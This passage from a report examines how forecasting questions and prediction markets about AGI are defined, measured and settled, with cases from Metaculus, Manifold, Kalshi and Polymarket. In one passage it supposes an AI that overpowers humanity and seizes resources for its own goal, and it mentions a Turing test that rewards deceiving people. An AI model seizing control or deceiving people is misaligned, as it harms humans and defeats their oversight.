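The meaning of "AGI" can also change before the deadline, and none of these contracts defines the term. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI was once a term for technical papers, but its meaning has shifted.

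The mid-2026 forecasts suggest that people expected a company to announce AGI before any system passed the tests. In June, traders thought it more likely than not that some company would announce AGI before 2029. A few weeks later, the median forecast for Metaculus's harder set of tests was late 2030. The comparison is only rough, because the traders and the forecasters are different people and market prices are imperfect measures of probability.

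### Economic outcomes

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so question writers can look for that effect in statistics. World output has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, and researchers on explosive growth often use a threshold of 30%, about ten times that rate. A careful criterion would be the first year in which world output, adjusted for inflation, is more than 30% above its previous peak.

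The phrase "every earlier year" excludes a rebound from a disaster. If output fell by 40% and then rose by 50%, growth would exceed 30%, but output would be only 90% of its earlier peak.

Matthew Barnett wrote a Metaculus question that applies this formula to energy, asking when world energy consumption will "first exceed 130% of every prior year". *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the choice of energy. If AI overpowered humanity and seized all available resources for its own goal, GDP might collapse while energy use soared. The gap between a forecaster's answers to the energy question and to one about economic impact might therefore show how likely they thought such a catastrophe was.

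The output version is slow to settle because it relies on national accounts. If growth surged in January, the earliest plausible settlement would come about fifteen months later, in April of the following year, when the International Monetary Fund publishes its estimate of the full year's world growth. Many of the national figures behind that estimate are preliminary, and statistical agencies revise them for years. For instance, official figures showed a British recession in 2011–12 until a revision removed it in June 2013.

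A revision of half a percentage point would matter only near the threshold, where it could reverse the answer, for example by turning growth of 30.3% into 29.8%. Revisions would probably be larger than usual in an economy changing so fast. To adjust for inflation, statisticians have to compare prices between years, which is difficult when many products are new and others have become nearly free.

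Measured world growth also depends on whether statisticians combine national economies at market exchange rates or adjust for differences in price levels. A question therefore has to specify the publisher, the release and the method. Energy consumption is simpler because it is measured in physical units and needs no adjustment for inflation, although the annual world figures take about six months to appear.

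Growth in world output is fairly close to what people mean by transformative AI, but a threshold of 30% a year is demanding. Growth during the industrial revolution averaged under 3% a year, so the comparison with that period works only if it is based on how much growth accelerates rather than on the growth rate. AI could also transform medicine or warfare without adding 30% to world output in any one year.

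Output is a much worse stand-in for AGI. On Metaculus, 35 forecasters estimated average annual growth in world output five years after AGI. In mid-2026 their median was 7.41%, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 3.38% to 11.6%. At the median rate, which is more than twice the recent one, output would take between three and four years to grow by 30%. If those forecasters are right, a question that requires 30% growth in a single year would probably remain open long after AGI arrived.

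### Agreement among experts

A question writer can also leave the judgment to experts in the field. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* would resolve yes if, "in retrospect by the end of 2025", someone had achieved weak AGI and industry experts agreed. The market's description links to the easier Metaculus question, which had a median forecast of October 18, 2025 at the time the market opened.

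Traders read this rule differently. One expected the Metaculus criteria to apply literally and bet on "no" because of the Montezuma's Revenge and "unified system" requirements. Another declined to bet because they considered "industry experts" biased, and asked for a definition instead.

Expert judgment has the advantage that experts can consider evidence nobody anticipated when writing the question. The NBER committee did so in 2020, when it consulted the household survey because the employer survey counted workers on paid furlough as employed. But that committee has named members and a published definition of a recession, whereas the Manifold market did not specify who counted as an industry expert, how many had to agree, or how their opinions would be gathered.

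Its deadline was also a problem, because the event and the experts' retrospective verdict on it both had to come by the same date. If experts needed six months to agree, a system released after June 2025 could not have produced a "yes", however capable it was.

Experts might agree on a clear case within weeks, but they might disagree for years about a system that meets some definitions of AGI and not others. Their verdict could reflect the concept of AGI better than any test score, since they can consider the whole system. But it would also shift with any change in how the field uses the term, and experts who work for AI companies have a financial interest in the answer.

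### Task lists and a Turing test bet

A task list is like a test battery, but it is made up of work that people recognize as valuable or difficult. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, drew up ten tasks for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, they treated success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus returned to the list when he responded to Huang's declaration.

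Six of the tasks are things that a capable professional or an attentive amateur can do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and the characters' motives, and know when to laugh
- do much the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
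- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language

A seventh is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check. The other three are to write Pulitzer-caliber books, write Oscar-caliber screenplays and make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

Requiring eight tasks out of ten makes the list less vulnerable to one odd item. A battery resolves only when its last condition is met, whereas this list could settle at the eighth success, even without the other two. However, three of the tasks refer to a prize, so AI cannot reach eight without at least one prize-caliber achievement. Those three are also the hardest to judge quickly. Nobel committees often wait decades to see which discoveries last, and the judges of a bet would have to guess that verdict much sooner.

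An older bet relies on a single test. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $10,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview a computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate. The judges then rank the four candidates by how human they seem. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be as high as or higher than those of at least two of the people.

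Such a test could produce a result within days, once somebody organized it. It would measure how well a machine can imitate a person in a long conversation, which takes broad knowledge and common sense but not, for example, the ability to run a project for a month. Even a very capable system might fail, because it showed more knowledge than a person would have or because its developers had trained it to disclose that it is an AI.

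### How the kinds compare

The times below run from the event that each kind is meant to detect, and assume that nobody disputes the result.

| Kind | What it measures | How soon it could settle | How far it can drift from the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test battery (Metaculus) | Whether one system has a fixed set of skills | Days after a full demonstration or a credible statement by the developers; much longer if neither comes | Moderately, in both directions: a system can pass without broad ability, or fail on one unusual task |
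| Announcement (Kalshi, Polymarket) | Whether a company claims to have AGI | The same day | Very far: the company chooses the definition and the timing |
| Economic outcome (output or energy) | The size of the change in the world economy | Four to six months after the year ends; a year or more for revised output figures | Moderately for transformative AI; very far for AGI, which could arrive years earlier |
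| Expert agreement (Manifold) | Opinion in the field | Weeks in a clear case; years in the gray zone | Little at first, but more if experts change how they use the term or have a stake in the answer |
| Task list (Marcus–Brundage) | Range and quality of work | Weeks after the eighth success, or longer if judges must assess a prize-caliber work | Moderately: the list covers varied mental work but leaves out most ordinary jobs |
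| Turing test bet (Kurzweil–Kapor) | Imitation of a person in conversation | Days after a formal test | Far: conversation is only one ability, and a capable system can fail by seeming unlike a person |

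## How do the criteria fail when a question must be settled?

Resolution criteria that look easy to check when written can be unusable when the question has to be settled. AI questions are especially prone to this problem because they can stay open far longer than AI tests stay useful. Anthony's question about weakly general AI opened in January 2020 and is scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2200. By comparison, leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, when it appeared in March 2026, and by early September one had scored 99.9%.

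### A contest that no longer exists

On September 24, 2021, Metaculus opened a question on when the Loebner Prize, the Turing test contest for chatbots, would award its silver medal. It voided the question as "ambiguous" on October 27 of that year, although forecasting was due to stay open until March 2025. Metaculus probably did so because the contest had stopped. Its organizers last held it in 2019.

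Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) had only five forecasters, with a median of July 2031. They put just 0.5% beyond the end of the scale in 2100, which is where a medal that is never awarded belongs, so they don't seem to have considered that the contest might be over. Five forecasters are too few to generalize from, but the mistake is easy to make, because a question about when a program will win a prize leads people to think about the programs and hardly at all about the organizers' plans.

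Voiding that question did very little harm, but other questions depend on the same kind of test. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts but still unresolved. Another Metaculus question is about how many years will pass between the silver Turing test and AGI, for which 41 forecasters gave a median of 1.3 years. If nobody can establish when a system passed the silver test, those years can't be counted, so one unusable test can make several questions impossible to resolve.

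The weakly general AI question is better protected because it asks for performance at the level of the silver medal rather than the medal itself. That level is still meaningful now that the contest has ended, but somebody would have to organize an equivalent test and persuade others that it was equivalent.

### One outdated condition

The Montezuma's Revenge condition is probably the one delaying resolution of the weakly general AI question. It requires a system to explore 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

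Montezuma's Revenge may not have looked like the main obstacle in 2020. A 2017 Metaculus question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?*, had drawn 90 forecasters, and their last estimate was June 2019. Developers then put most of their effort into language models, which became good at conversation and school mathematics. The developers had little reason to teach those models an old Atari game.

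Published results come close to meeting the condition but don't meet it. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by showing it four frames of the game at a time and asking for the next move. GPT-4o scored 0, while human players scored 4,753. It could identify the goal, such as fetching a key, but consistently failed to carry out the moves. This is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-4o is old and had no chance to practice.

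A specialized program did much better a few months later. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (2026) describes AgentOWL, which uses a language model to propose sub-goals and help learn how the game works. In each of three runs, AgentOWL needed at most a million steps of play to master all 18 goals the researchers had set. Standard learning programs got stuck at 13. The result held even with a small language model that fits on one consumer graphics chip.

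A million steps is well inside the limit of 100 hours of play. If each step lasts four frames, as is usual in this research, AgentOWL played for the equivalent of about 18.5 hours at the game's 60 frames a second. But mastering 18 chosen goals is different from exploring 24 rooms, and AgentOWL can't also hold a convincing conversation and take the SAT, which the "single unified software system" rule requires.

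No system appears to have met all four conditions, and the question was still open in July 2026, six and a half years after it was posted. The game itself is probably within reach of current methods, and forecasters seem to have agreed. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which allows under 30 minutes of learning instead of 100 hours, had a median of April 29, 2026, almost eighteen months earlier than the median for the whole battery at about the same time. Different people made the two forecasts, and "learn to play" may be a lower bar than 24 rooms, but the gap suggests that much of the expected delay came from something other than the game's difficulty.

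### Tests that nobody runs as written

That delay may be partly due to having no one to run the test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game far more complex than Montezuma's Revenge. The run took about a day and cost $571 at list prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.

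A hobbyist known as CozyBlaze set up GPT-6 Astra's run through the puzzle game *Portal*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra模型自主通关3D解谜游戏《传送门》* (2026) that the software paused the game while the model was thinking and sent it the character's position along with screenshots. The position data would break the Montezuma's Revenge condition, which allows only the screen and standard controls. The pauses might break it too, but the condition limits hours of play, and time spent paused arguably doesn't count. CozyBlaze acknowledged that the run should not count as a standardized benchmark.

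The criteria require a demonstration or a statement by the developers. Anyone who watched Astra finish Portal would reasonably suspect that it could handle a simpler game from 1984, but that suspicion isn't enough to settle the question.

Two of the other conditions are awkward to test for reasons that have little to do with ability:

- The SAT condition allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. Developers train on huge collections of text and rarely publish what is in them, so outsiders can't verify this, and a recent model has very likely seen more than ten.
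- A judge in a Turing test can ask how to make a chemical weapon. Most commercial models will refuse in a recognizable way. A developer could build a version that talks its way around the question as a person would, but it has good reasons not to.

AGI Society ran into the same shortage of evidence when it compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. For Turing's original imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had evaluated Astra directly on several other tests. Some of the most impressive evidence also came from a different system. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra then formalized and verified it. Under a rule that requires one unified system, Astra gets no credit for finding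 that proof.

A statement by the developers could replace the missing tests, but it has to address the listed conditions, and companies have no particular reason to mention Winograd schemas or 24 rooms. The panel of the author and two experts can't replace the tests either, because in the easier question it votes only if people dispute a result. If nobody runs the tests and no developer makes such a statement, the criteria don't require an answer before 2200.

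### One model, two scores

Even when a respected organization runs the test, it can report more than one score. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into simple turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% on one setup and 99.9% on another.

The two setups differ in what information stays available to the model. The standard setup, which treats every developer's models alike, carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other setup, which uses an adapter for the developer's own system, preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on work it has already done.

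| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (cost to the nearest $1,000) | Adapted setup (cost to the nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |

The question "Will any model score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by September 30, 2026?" would therefore resolve yes on the adapted setup and, on these results, no on the standard one. The effort level also changes the score on the standard setup by 24 points. The problem remained with Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

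Which score should count depends on what the question is for. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but the adapted score seems like better evidence of whether an ability exists. The adapter lets the model reuse its own work, and the higher score did not come from more computing, since those runs cost less. A forecaster could defend either score, so a question that names only a benchmark and a percentage leaves room for dispute.

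### Benchmarks that change

A benchmark can also change between the day of the forecast and the day of resolution. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists what a score depends on. In simplified form:

*Y* = *h*(θ; *b*, *v*, *p*, *r*, *j*) + ε

Here *Y* is the score, θ the model's underlying ability, *b* the benchmark, *v* the benchmark's version, *p* the way of prompting and running the model, *r* the computing budget during the test, *j* the judge or scoring method, and ε random error. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, *p* differed between the two setups. Costa's audit of 62 AI systems and 12 versioned benchmarks up to August 12, 2026, shows how much *v* can matter.

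The clearest example comes from the research group METR, which measures AI models by their time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Seven models in the audit have results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of this measure. If the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a line fitted to the seven models on a logarithmic scale would have a slope of 1. Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. So if one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it is about 2.3 times the other's on the new one.

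If horizons double every six months on the old version, the same progress looks like a doubling about every five months on the new one. Starting from one hour on both versions, the horizon reaches 64 hours after six doublings, which take three years on the old version and two and a half on the new. The resolution date of a question about a 64-hour horizon could therefore shift by half a year without any change in the models. The confidence interval is wide, though, and at its lower end the shift is less than a month.

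Costa's comparison of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro is less conclusive. Six systems have scores on both. In raw percentages, the slope is 1.31, which suggests that the new test spreads the systems further apart. On a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the slope is 0.98, which suggests that the spacing hardly changed. Costa also warns that the two tests have different questions and answer options. Reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, several times more than either comparison has.

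The audit also found that 52 of 71 quantitative findings about AI progress, or 73.2%, came from METR's time horizon program. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to having fewer than two sources of equal size. Costa doesn't blame METR, whose careful documentation made the audit possible, but results from one set of tasks can share the same errors. If METR changed its tasks or stopped, forecasters would lose most of this record, much as they lost the Loebner Prize. METR's share of all published evidence is probably smaller, because Costa chose the systems to try to link capability with computing power and did not try to include every system.

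That attempt failed for a related reason. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Developers had not disclosed enough to estimate training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a METR horizon. A forecaster who extrapolates from training compute to capability therefore relies on very few direct observations.

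METR has since had to change its tests again, because a test that models complete almost every time can't measure further progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Anyone settling a question written for the earlier tasks must now decide whether results on the new ones count.

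### Remarks that resemble announcements

Contracts that depend on a company's announcement avoid these measurement problems, but someone still has to decide whether a statement counts as an announcement. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made remarks about GPT-6 Astra that came close to being one.

Brockman gave his personal opinion that "we're there" and called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He also suggested that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra. That suggestion is a prediction about a later judgment. It is compatible with AGI having arrived in September 2026, but someone could accept it without yet announcing that AGI has arrived.

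AGI Society objected on September 10 that neither man had specified what would count as AGI, and that no generally accepted empirical test for it exists. This objection does not affect the contracts, which depend only on whether OpenAI made the announcement.

The remarks seem to count as a "no" on Kalshi's OpenAI contract, which relies on OpenAI alone. Brockman gave a personal view in an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, and Huang doesn't speak for OpenAI.

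Polymarket's contract is harder to settle. Its 2025 version accepted an announcement by "an official representative" that OpenAI had created AGI. As OpenAI's president, Brockman would normally count as an official representative, and "we're there" could mean that OpenAI has created AGI. But he specified that this was a personal opinion, and an opinion about whether AGI exists is a little different from an announcement that the company has built it. "No" is probably still the stronger reading, but a trader holding "yes" shares could make a case for the other one.

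The 2025 version's backup source was a consensus of credible reporting, which would not have helped much because news outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had made the claim. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* was among the reports that attributed it to the company. ClearMarket, a site that grades the rules of prediction markets, had already given the current Polymarket contract a C in *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* because the contract relies on several sources with no way to break a tie.

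In early June 2026, that contract's price implied a 12% chance of an announcement before 2027. A share bought for 12 cents pays a dollar if the answer is yes, so traders have good reason to dispute whether a statement counts as an announcement or a personal opinion.

### How often questions fail

These cases show how questions can go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens. People remember and discuss these questions because they failed, so a collection of them will make failure look common.

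A useful void rate would be the share of all closed questions on a platform that were voided, calculated separately for each subject. Comparing AI with elections or sports would also require matching questions by how long they stayed open, because problems have less time to arise with a question about next week's match than with one about AGI.

Even a careful count of voided questions would miss some failures. It would miss the stalled condition in the weakly general AI question, because nobody has voided that question. It would also miss questions that an adjudicator settled wrongly, because they look the same in the platform's records as those settled correctly. Finding those errors requires re-judging a random sample of resolved questions from the evidence, preferably without knowing the original answers.

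### What better wording can fix

Some criteria fail because of careless or incomplete wording, and others because of the concept they try to capture. One way to tell which is to ask whether an extra sentence, written in advance, would have settled the question without changing what it was about.

Question writers can fix these criteria without deciding what intelligence is. A question about ARC-AGI-3 needs only a sentence that names the setup and effort level, and a question about METR's time horizons needs one that names the version and the set of tasks. The Loebner question needed an instruction for what to do if the contest ended.

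Sometimes the criteria are written down, but forecasters haven't read them. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten wondered what would count as an AI-created song in a forecasting contest, since it might include a human composition with an AI voice or an AI draft that people had heavily edited. The commenter's estimates ranged from about 80% to 5% depending on the answer. Another reader replied that the full criteria were one click away. An average of forecasts from people who hadn't read them would have mixed answers to different questions.

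Montezuma's Revenge is harder to classify. Anthony could have left the game out, but it tested whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task from the screen, which an exam doesn't test. Allowing a substitute game or setting a date to review the conditions would have helped, but either would also have given somebody discretion over what the question meant.

More detailed wording has a cost of its own, because every named test is another thing that can disappear or change. If a question depends on *n* tests, and each has an independent chance *p* of becoming unusable before the question settles, the chance of losing at least one is

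1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a question depends on four tests, and each independently has a 10% chance of becoming unusable, there is a 34% chance that at least one will. The question's writer can reduce this risk by requiring only some of the tests, for example three out of four, or by allowing replacements, though someone must then judge whether a replacement is fair.

The September 2026 claims show the limits of precise wording. Polymarket could specify that only a signed statement on OpenAI's website counts, which would let its contract settle cleanly, but people would still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. More test results might not end that disagreement, because the existing ones already support different answers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Someone has to decide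 how weak a general intelligence can be at one kind of work, because the scores don't set that threshold.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is about as direct a sign of efficiency as such a test can give. ARC Prize still cautions against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The definition covers every skill a human can learn, but a benchmark can test only some of them, so a skeptic can always ask for evidence of another.

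## Who settles a disputed question, and how well?

When a question's criteria are ambiguous, the answer depends on who decides. Metaculus leaves the decision to its staff, and Manifold usually leaves it to whoever wrote the question. Kalshi rules on its own contracts, while Polymarket sends disputes to a vote by anonymous holders of a cryptocurrency token. Researchers have also tested using language models to resolve questions.

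### Metaculus: staff, councils and a committee of three

Only administrators can resolve public questions on Metaculus. Users can ask for a ruling or point out a flaw in the criteria by tagging the staff in a comment. Objecting early helps, because staff apply a higher standard of evidence to complaints that nobody raised while the question was open. They can reverse a resolution if they later find it was wrong given the information available at the time. Staff seem to have little to gain from either answer, because most questions carry points rather than money, although some tournaments pay cash prizes.

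Staff follow the written criteria wherever they can. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, which forecasters accept when they take part. Staff will often void a question that two careful readers could reasonably understand differently, because scoring both by one reading would be unfair to one of them. They can also clarify an open question, but they prefer to do so before many people have made forecasts that a change could hurt.

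Metaculus voids questions in two ways. Staff resolve a question as "ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and they "annul" it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't say what to do with them or rests on an assumption that failed. Forecasters get no score in either case. Annulment has existed only since April 2023. The Loebner Prize question, which Metaculus voided as ambiguous in 2021, would probably be annulled today, since the contest had stopped. Metaculus has historically voided about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. That figure covers every subject, so the rate for long-running AI questions could be quite different.

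If a source becomes defunct or obsolete, staff also try to replace it with a functional equivalent, unless the question forbids this. This could let some AI questions resolve after a benchmark disappears, though staff would have to judge which other benchmark is equivalent.

Judgments like that take time, and Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, though it makes exceptions for important ones. For questions that might be among the most consequential 1% on the platform, it can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group identified in the criteria with authority to settle the question. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus can choose a replacement.

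A majority vote of the author and two AI experts can instead settle the two well-known AGI questions, though the weakly general AI question allows this only after a dispute. In the harder question, whose criteria Manifold copies in a mirror market, the author must choose the two experts "in good faith". The author therefore has one vote, picks the people who hold the other two, and needs to persuade only one of them. The clause doesn't name a successor to the author, although the weakly general AI question is scheduled to stay open until 2200. Metaculus now tells question writers not to give authors any authority over resolution, so it probably wouldn't accept such a clause today.

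The committee has less power over the date, because both questions backdate the answer to the day the public first learned of the system. The answer is therefore the same whether the committee takes a week or three years to recognize the milestone, although forecasters still have to wait for the decision.

### Manifold: creators and moderators

Manifold leaves most rulings to the person who created the question, and it lets creators bet on their own markets. Under its guidelines, a volunteer or staff moderator can resolve a question at once if the answer is obvious and the creator has not bet, commented or posted a market for two weeks. An active creator gets a reminder and one day to respond.

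Ambiguous questions take longer to resolve. Moderators first ask the creator to decide, and may wait a couple of months for a reply. If that fails, three moderators must all agree on an answer. Otherwise the market resolves "N/A", which voids it.

Moderators can correct a creator's ruling if everyone agrees that it is wrong under the criteria, but they leave a ruling alone if it can be defended, even poorly. A creator who profits from an ambiguous ruling gets a warning and the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. These rules leave creators in control of their questions, but they also let some creators rule in their own favor.

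The creator of Manifold's market on whether weak AGI would arrive by the end of 2025 had a conflict of interest. The market required agreement among industry experts, and the creator planned to use common sense to decide whether they agreed. The creator had also bet on "no", expecting a system to qualify but doubting that the experts would recognize it. That reasoning was honest and openly explained, but the creator still stood to gain from finding no consensus.

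Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* lost its judge when its creator, a user called RemNi, deleted their account. People traded about 290,000 units of play money on the market, which was part of a series running to 2048. RemNi's short description of AGI required a system to "learn quickly" and "learn from experience", among other things, and nobody was left who could say what those phrases meant.

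A moderator who disclosed betting heavily on "no" across the series proposed copying another Manifold market's definition, which relies on a long and demanding Turing test. The main alternative was a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job. The moderator expected that definition to be harder to satisfy, which would favor "no" bets, and leaned toward the Turing test partly to avoid being accused of bias.

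Several traders objected to the Turing test. One had bet on "no" because they thought such a test was a poor criterion. Another pointed out that the big AI companies try to prevent their models from deceiving people, so AGI would arrive a year or two before a model passed a test that rewards deception. Critics of the remote-worker definition argued that a system could do useful office work without learning from experience. Voiding the market was also unpopular, because it could take back profits that traders had made years earlier.

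The choice of definition hardly mattered for 2025, since the market price implied only a 1.1% chance of "yes". It could matter a lot for later markets in the series, when a system might meet one definition and fail another. Disclosing the moderator's bet let traders discount the moderator's arguments, but it couldn't make the moderator neutral. Even a moderator who leaned against their own bet to look fair would be letting it influence the ruling.

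### A forecast that either rival could settle

Sometimes the people who disagree can act as the judges. By February 2022, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published forecasts about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Manifold's market on their disagreement, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, would resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

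Christiano and Yudkowsky made forecasts about slightly different things. Christiano required the AI to be built before the contest, so that it could not have trained on the problems. Yudkowsky's forecast was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, because he did not want an administrative condition to decide the outcome.

Traders later argued over whether OpenAI's o3-mini could qualify by solving the 2024 problems, which were public before OpenAI released it. One thought this should count if OpenAI could confirm that the model had not been trained on them. Another, who had bet 10,000 units of play money on "no", replied that the system had to exist before the contest. Christiano settled the argument by commenting that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree.

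Manifold resolved the market on December 9, 2025. The answer was presumably "yes", because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 problems in July. If so, the market was resolved more than four months after the announcements, which most people following the market had heard about within days.

A clear advantage of the arrangement was that the judges could explain what they had meant. An admission from the person who loses by it is also strong evidence. But Yudkowsky had given gold the higher probability, so a "yes" favored him, and the rule would have accepted his word alone. Requiring Christiano's acknowledgment would have been a stronger safeguard against a premature "yes", but it would also have let him delay the resolution by saying nothing. The method also requires two well-informed people who agree on what they are disputing. That is easier for a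 gold medal, which has a published score threshold each year, than for AGI, where two rivals might never agree that they had forecast the same thing.

### Rulings with real money at stake

Kalshi settles disputes internally, as Webull notes. The company that writes the contract also interprets it, which at least gives traders one organization to hold responsible. An exchange that matches buyers with sellers needs traders to keep trusting it, but doesn't need either side to win. Kalshi's detailed wording also leaves less to interpret in some contracts. Its broad AGI contract, for example, excludes phrases such as "near-AGI" in advance.

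Polymarket outsources its disputes to UMA, a blockchain protocol whose "oracle" supplies facts about the outside world to automated contracts. *Strange Judges* traces this arrangement to US regulation. Polymarket settled with the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission in 2022, and passing disputes to a scattered group of UMA token holders strengthened its claim to be an offshore platform outside US jurisdiction. Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve.

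The procedure, as Polymarket describes it, works like this:

1. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond.
2. Anyone can challenge the proposal within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A challenge starts a second round, with a new proposal and another chance to object.
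4. If someone challenges the second proposal, both sides submit evidence on the chat service Discord for 24 to 48 hours. UMA token holders then vote for about 48 hours.

A disputed question usually takes four to six days to settle. The winner of a dispute gets back their bond and half of the loser's. The other half goes to token holders who voted with the majority, as Bankless explains, and those who voted with the minority or didn't vote lose part of their staked tokens.

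The bond does little to discourage challenges in large markets. Suppose a trader's shares will pay *V* if a challenge succeeds and nothing if it fails, and that the bond is *b*. Leaving aside the share of the other side's bond, a challenge is worth making if its chance of success *q* satisfies

*qV* > (1 − *q*)*b*

For someone with 50,000 shares, each worth a dollar if the ruling goes their way, a $750 bond is worth risking whenever the chance of success exceeds about 1.5%. That makes it easy to contest correct answers as well as wrong ones.

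Votes are hard to undo. Once a market resolves, holders of winning shares can redeem them for a dollar each. Polymarket can't override the outcome, according to The Defiant (2026). But ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes an emergency mechanism that lets authorized accounts intervene in markets that group several yes-or-no questions. Polymarket can also influence a ruling by publishing "additional context" about a market's rules for voters to consider.

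### Three disputes about words and dates

Additional context was decisive in a market on whether Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between May 26 and May 31, but the public didn't learn of the sale until the company disclosed it on June 1, a day after the deadline.

Polymarket added a note on June 1 that confirmation outside the market's time frame would not count. People challenged two proposals to resolve the market as "no", and the question went to a vote, with $85 million at stake, according to The Defiant. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reported that "no" won on June 3 with 98.6% of the voting power. One trader claimed to have lost $500,000 after betting on June 1, when the market was still open.

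The near-unanimous vote does not show that "no" was the better reading of the original question. Voters in the minority lose tokens, so anyone who expected others to follow Polymarket's note had a reason to follow it too. People who had correctly bet that the company would sell lost their bets. Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency firm, argued that the original rules concerned the sale itself and that Polymarket had replaced them with a rule about confirmation. Under Polymarket's own policy, a clarification can't change a question's fundamental intent.

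The same problem could easily arise with AI. Suppose a company finishes a system that meets a question's criteria on December 20, 2027, describes it publicly on January 10, 2028, and outside experts confirm the result in June. By default, a date question on Metaculus resolves to the day the criteria were met, which is December 20. Under the backdating clause in the AGI questions, the answer is January 10. A market that had a deadline of December 31, 2027 and used Strategy's rule about confirmation would resolve "no". Each rule is defensible if forecasters know it beforehand.

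Other UMA disputes have been about the meaning of a single word. In 2025, voters had to settle a $237 million market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. They chose "no", although several news outlets had described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit. Later that year, traders put more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform by the end of December. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that the company had opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether it had gone "live". AI companies often give new models to selected users first, so question writers need to specify who must have access for a model to count as released.

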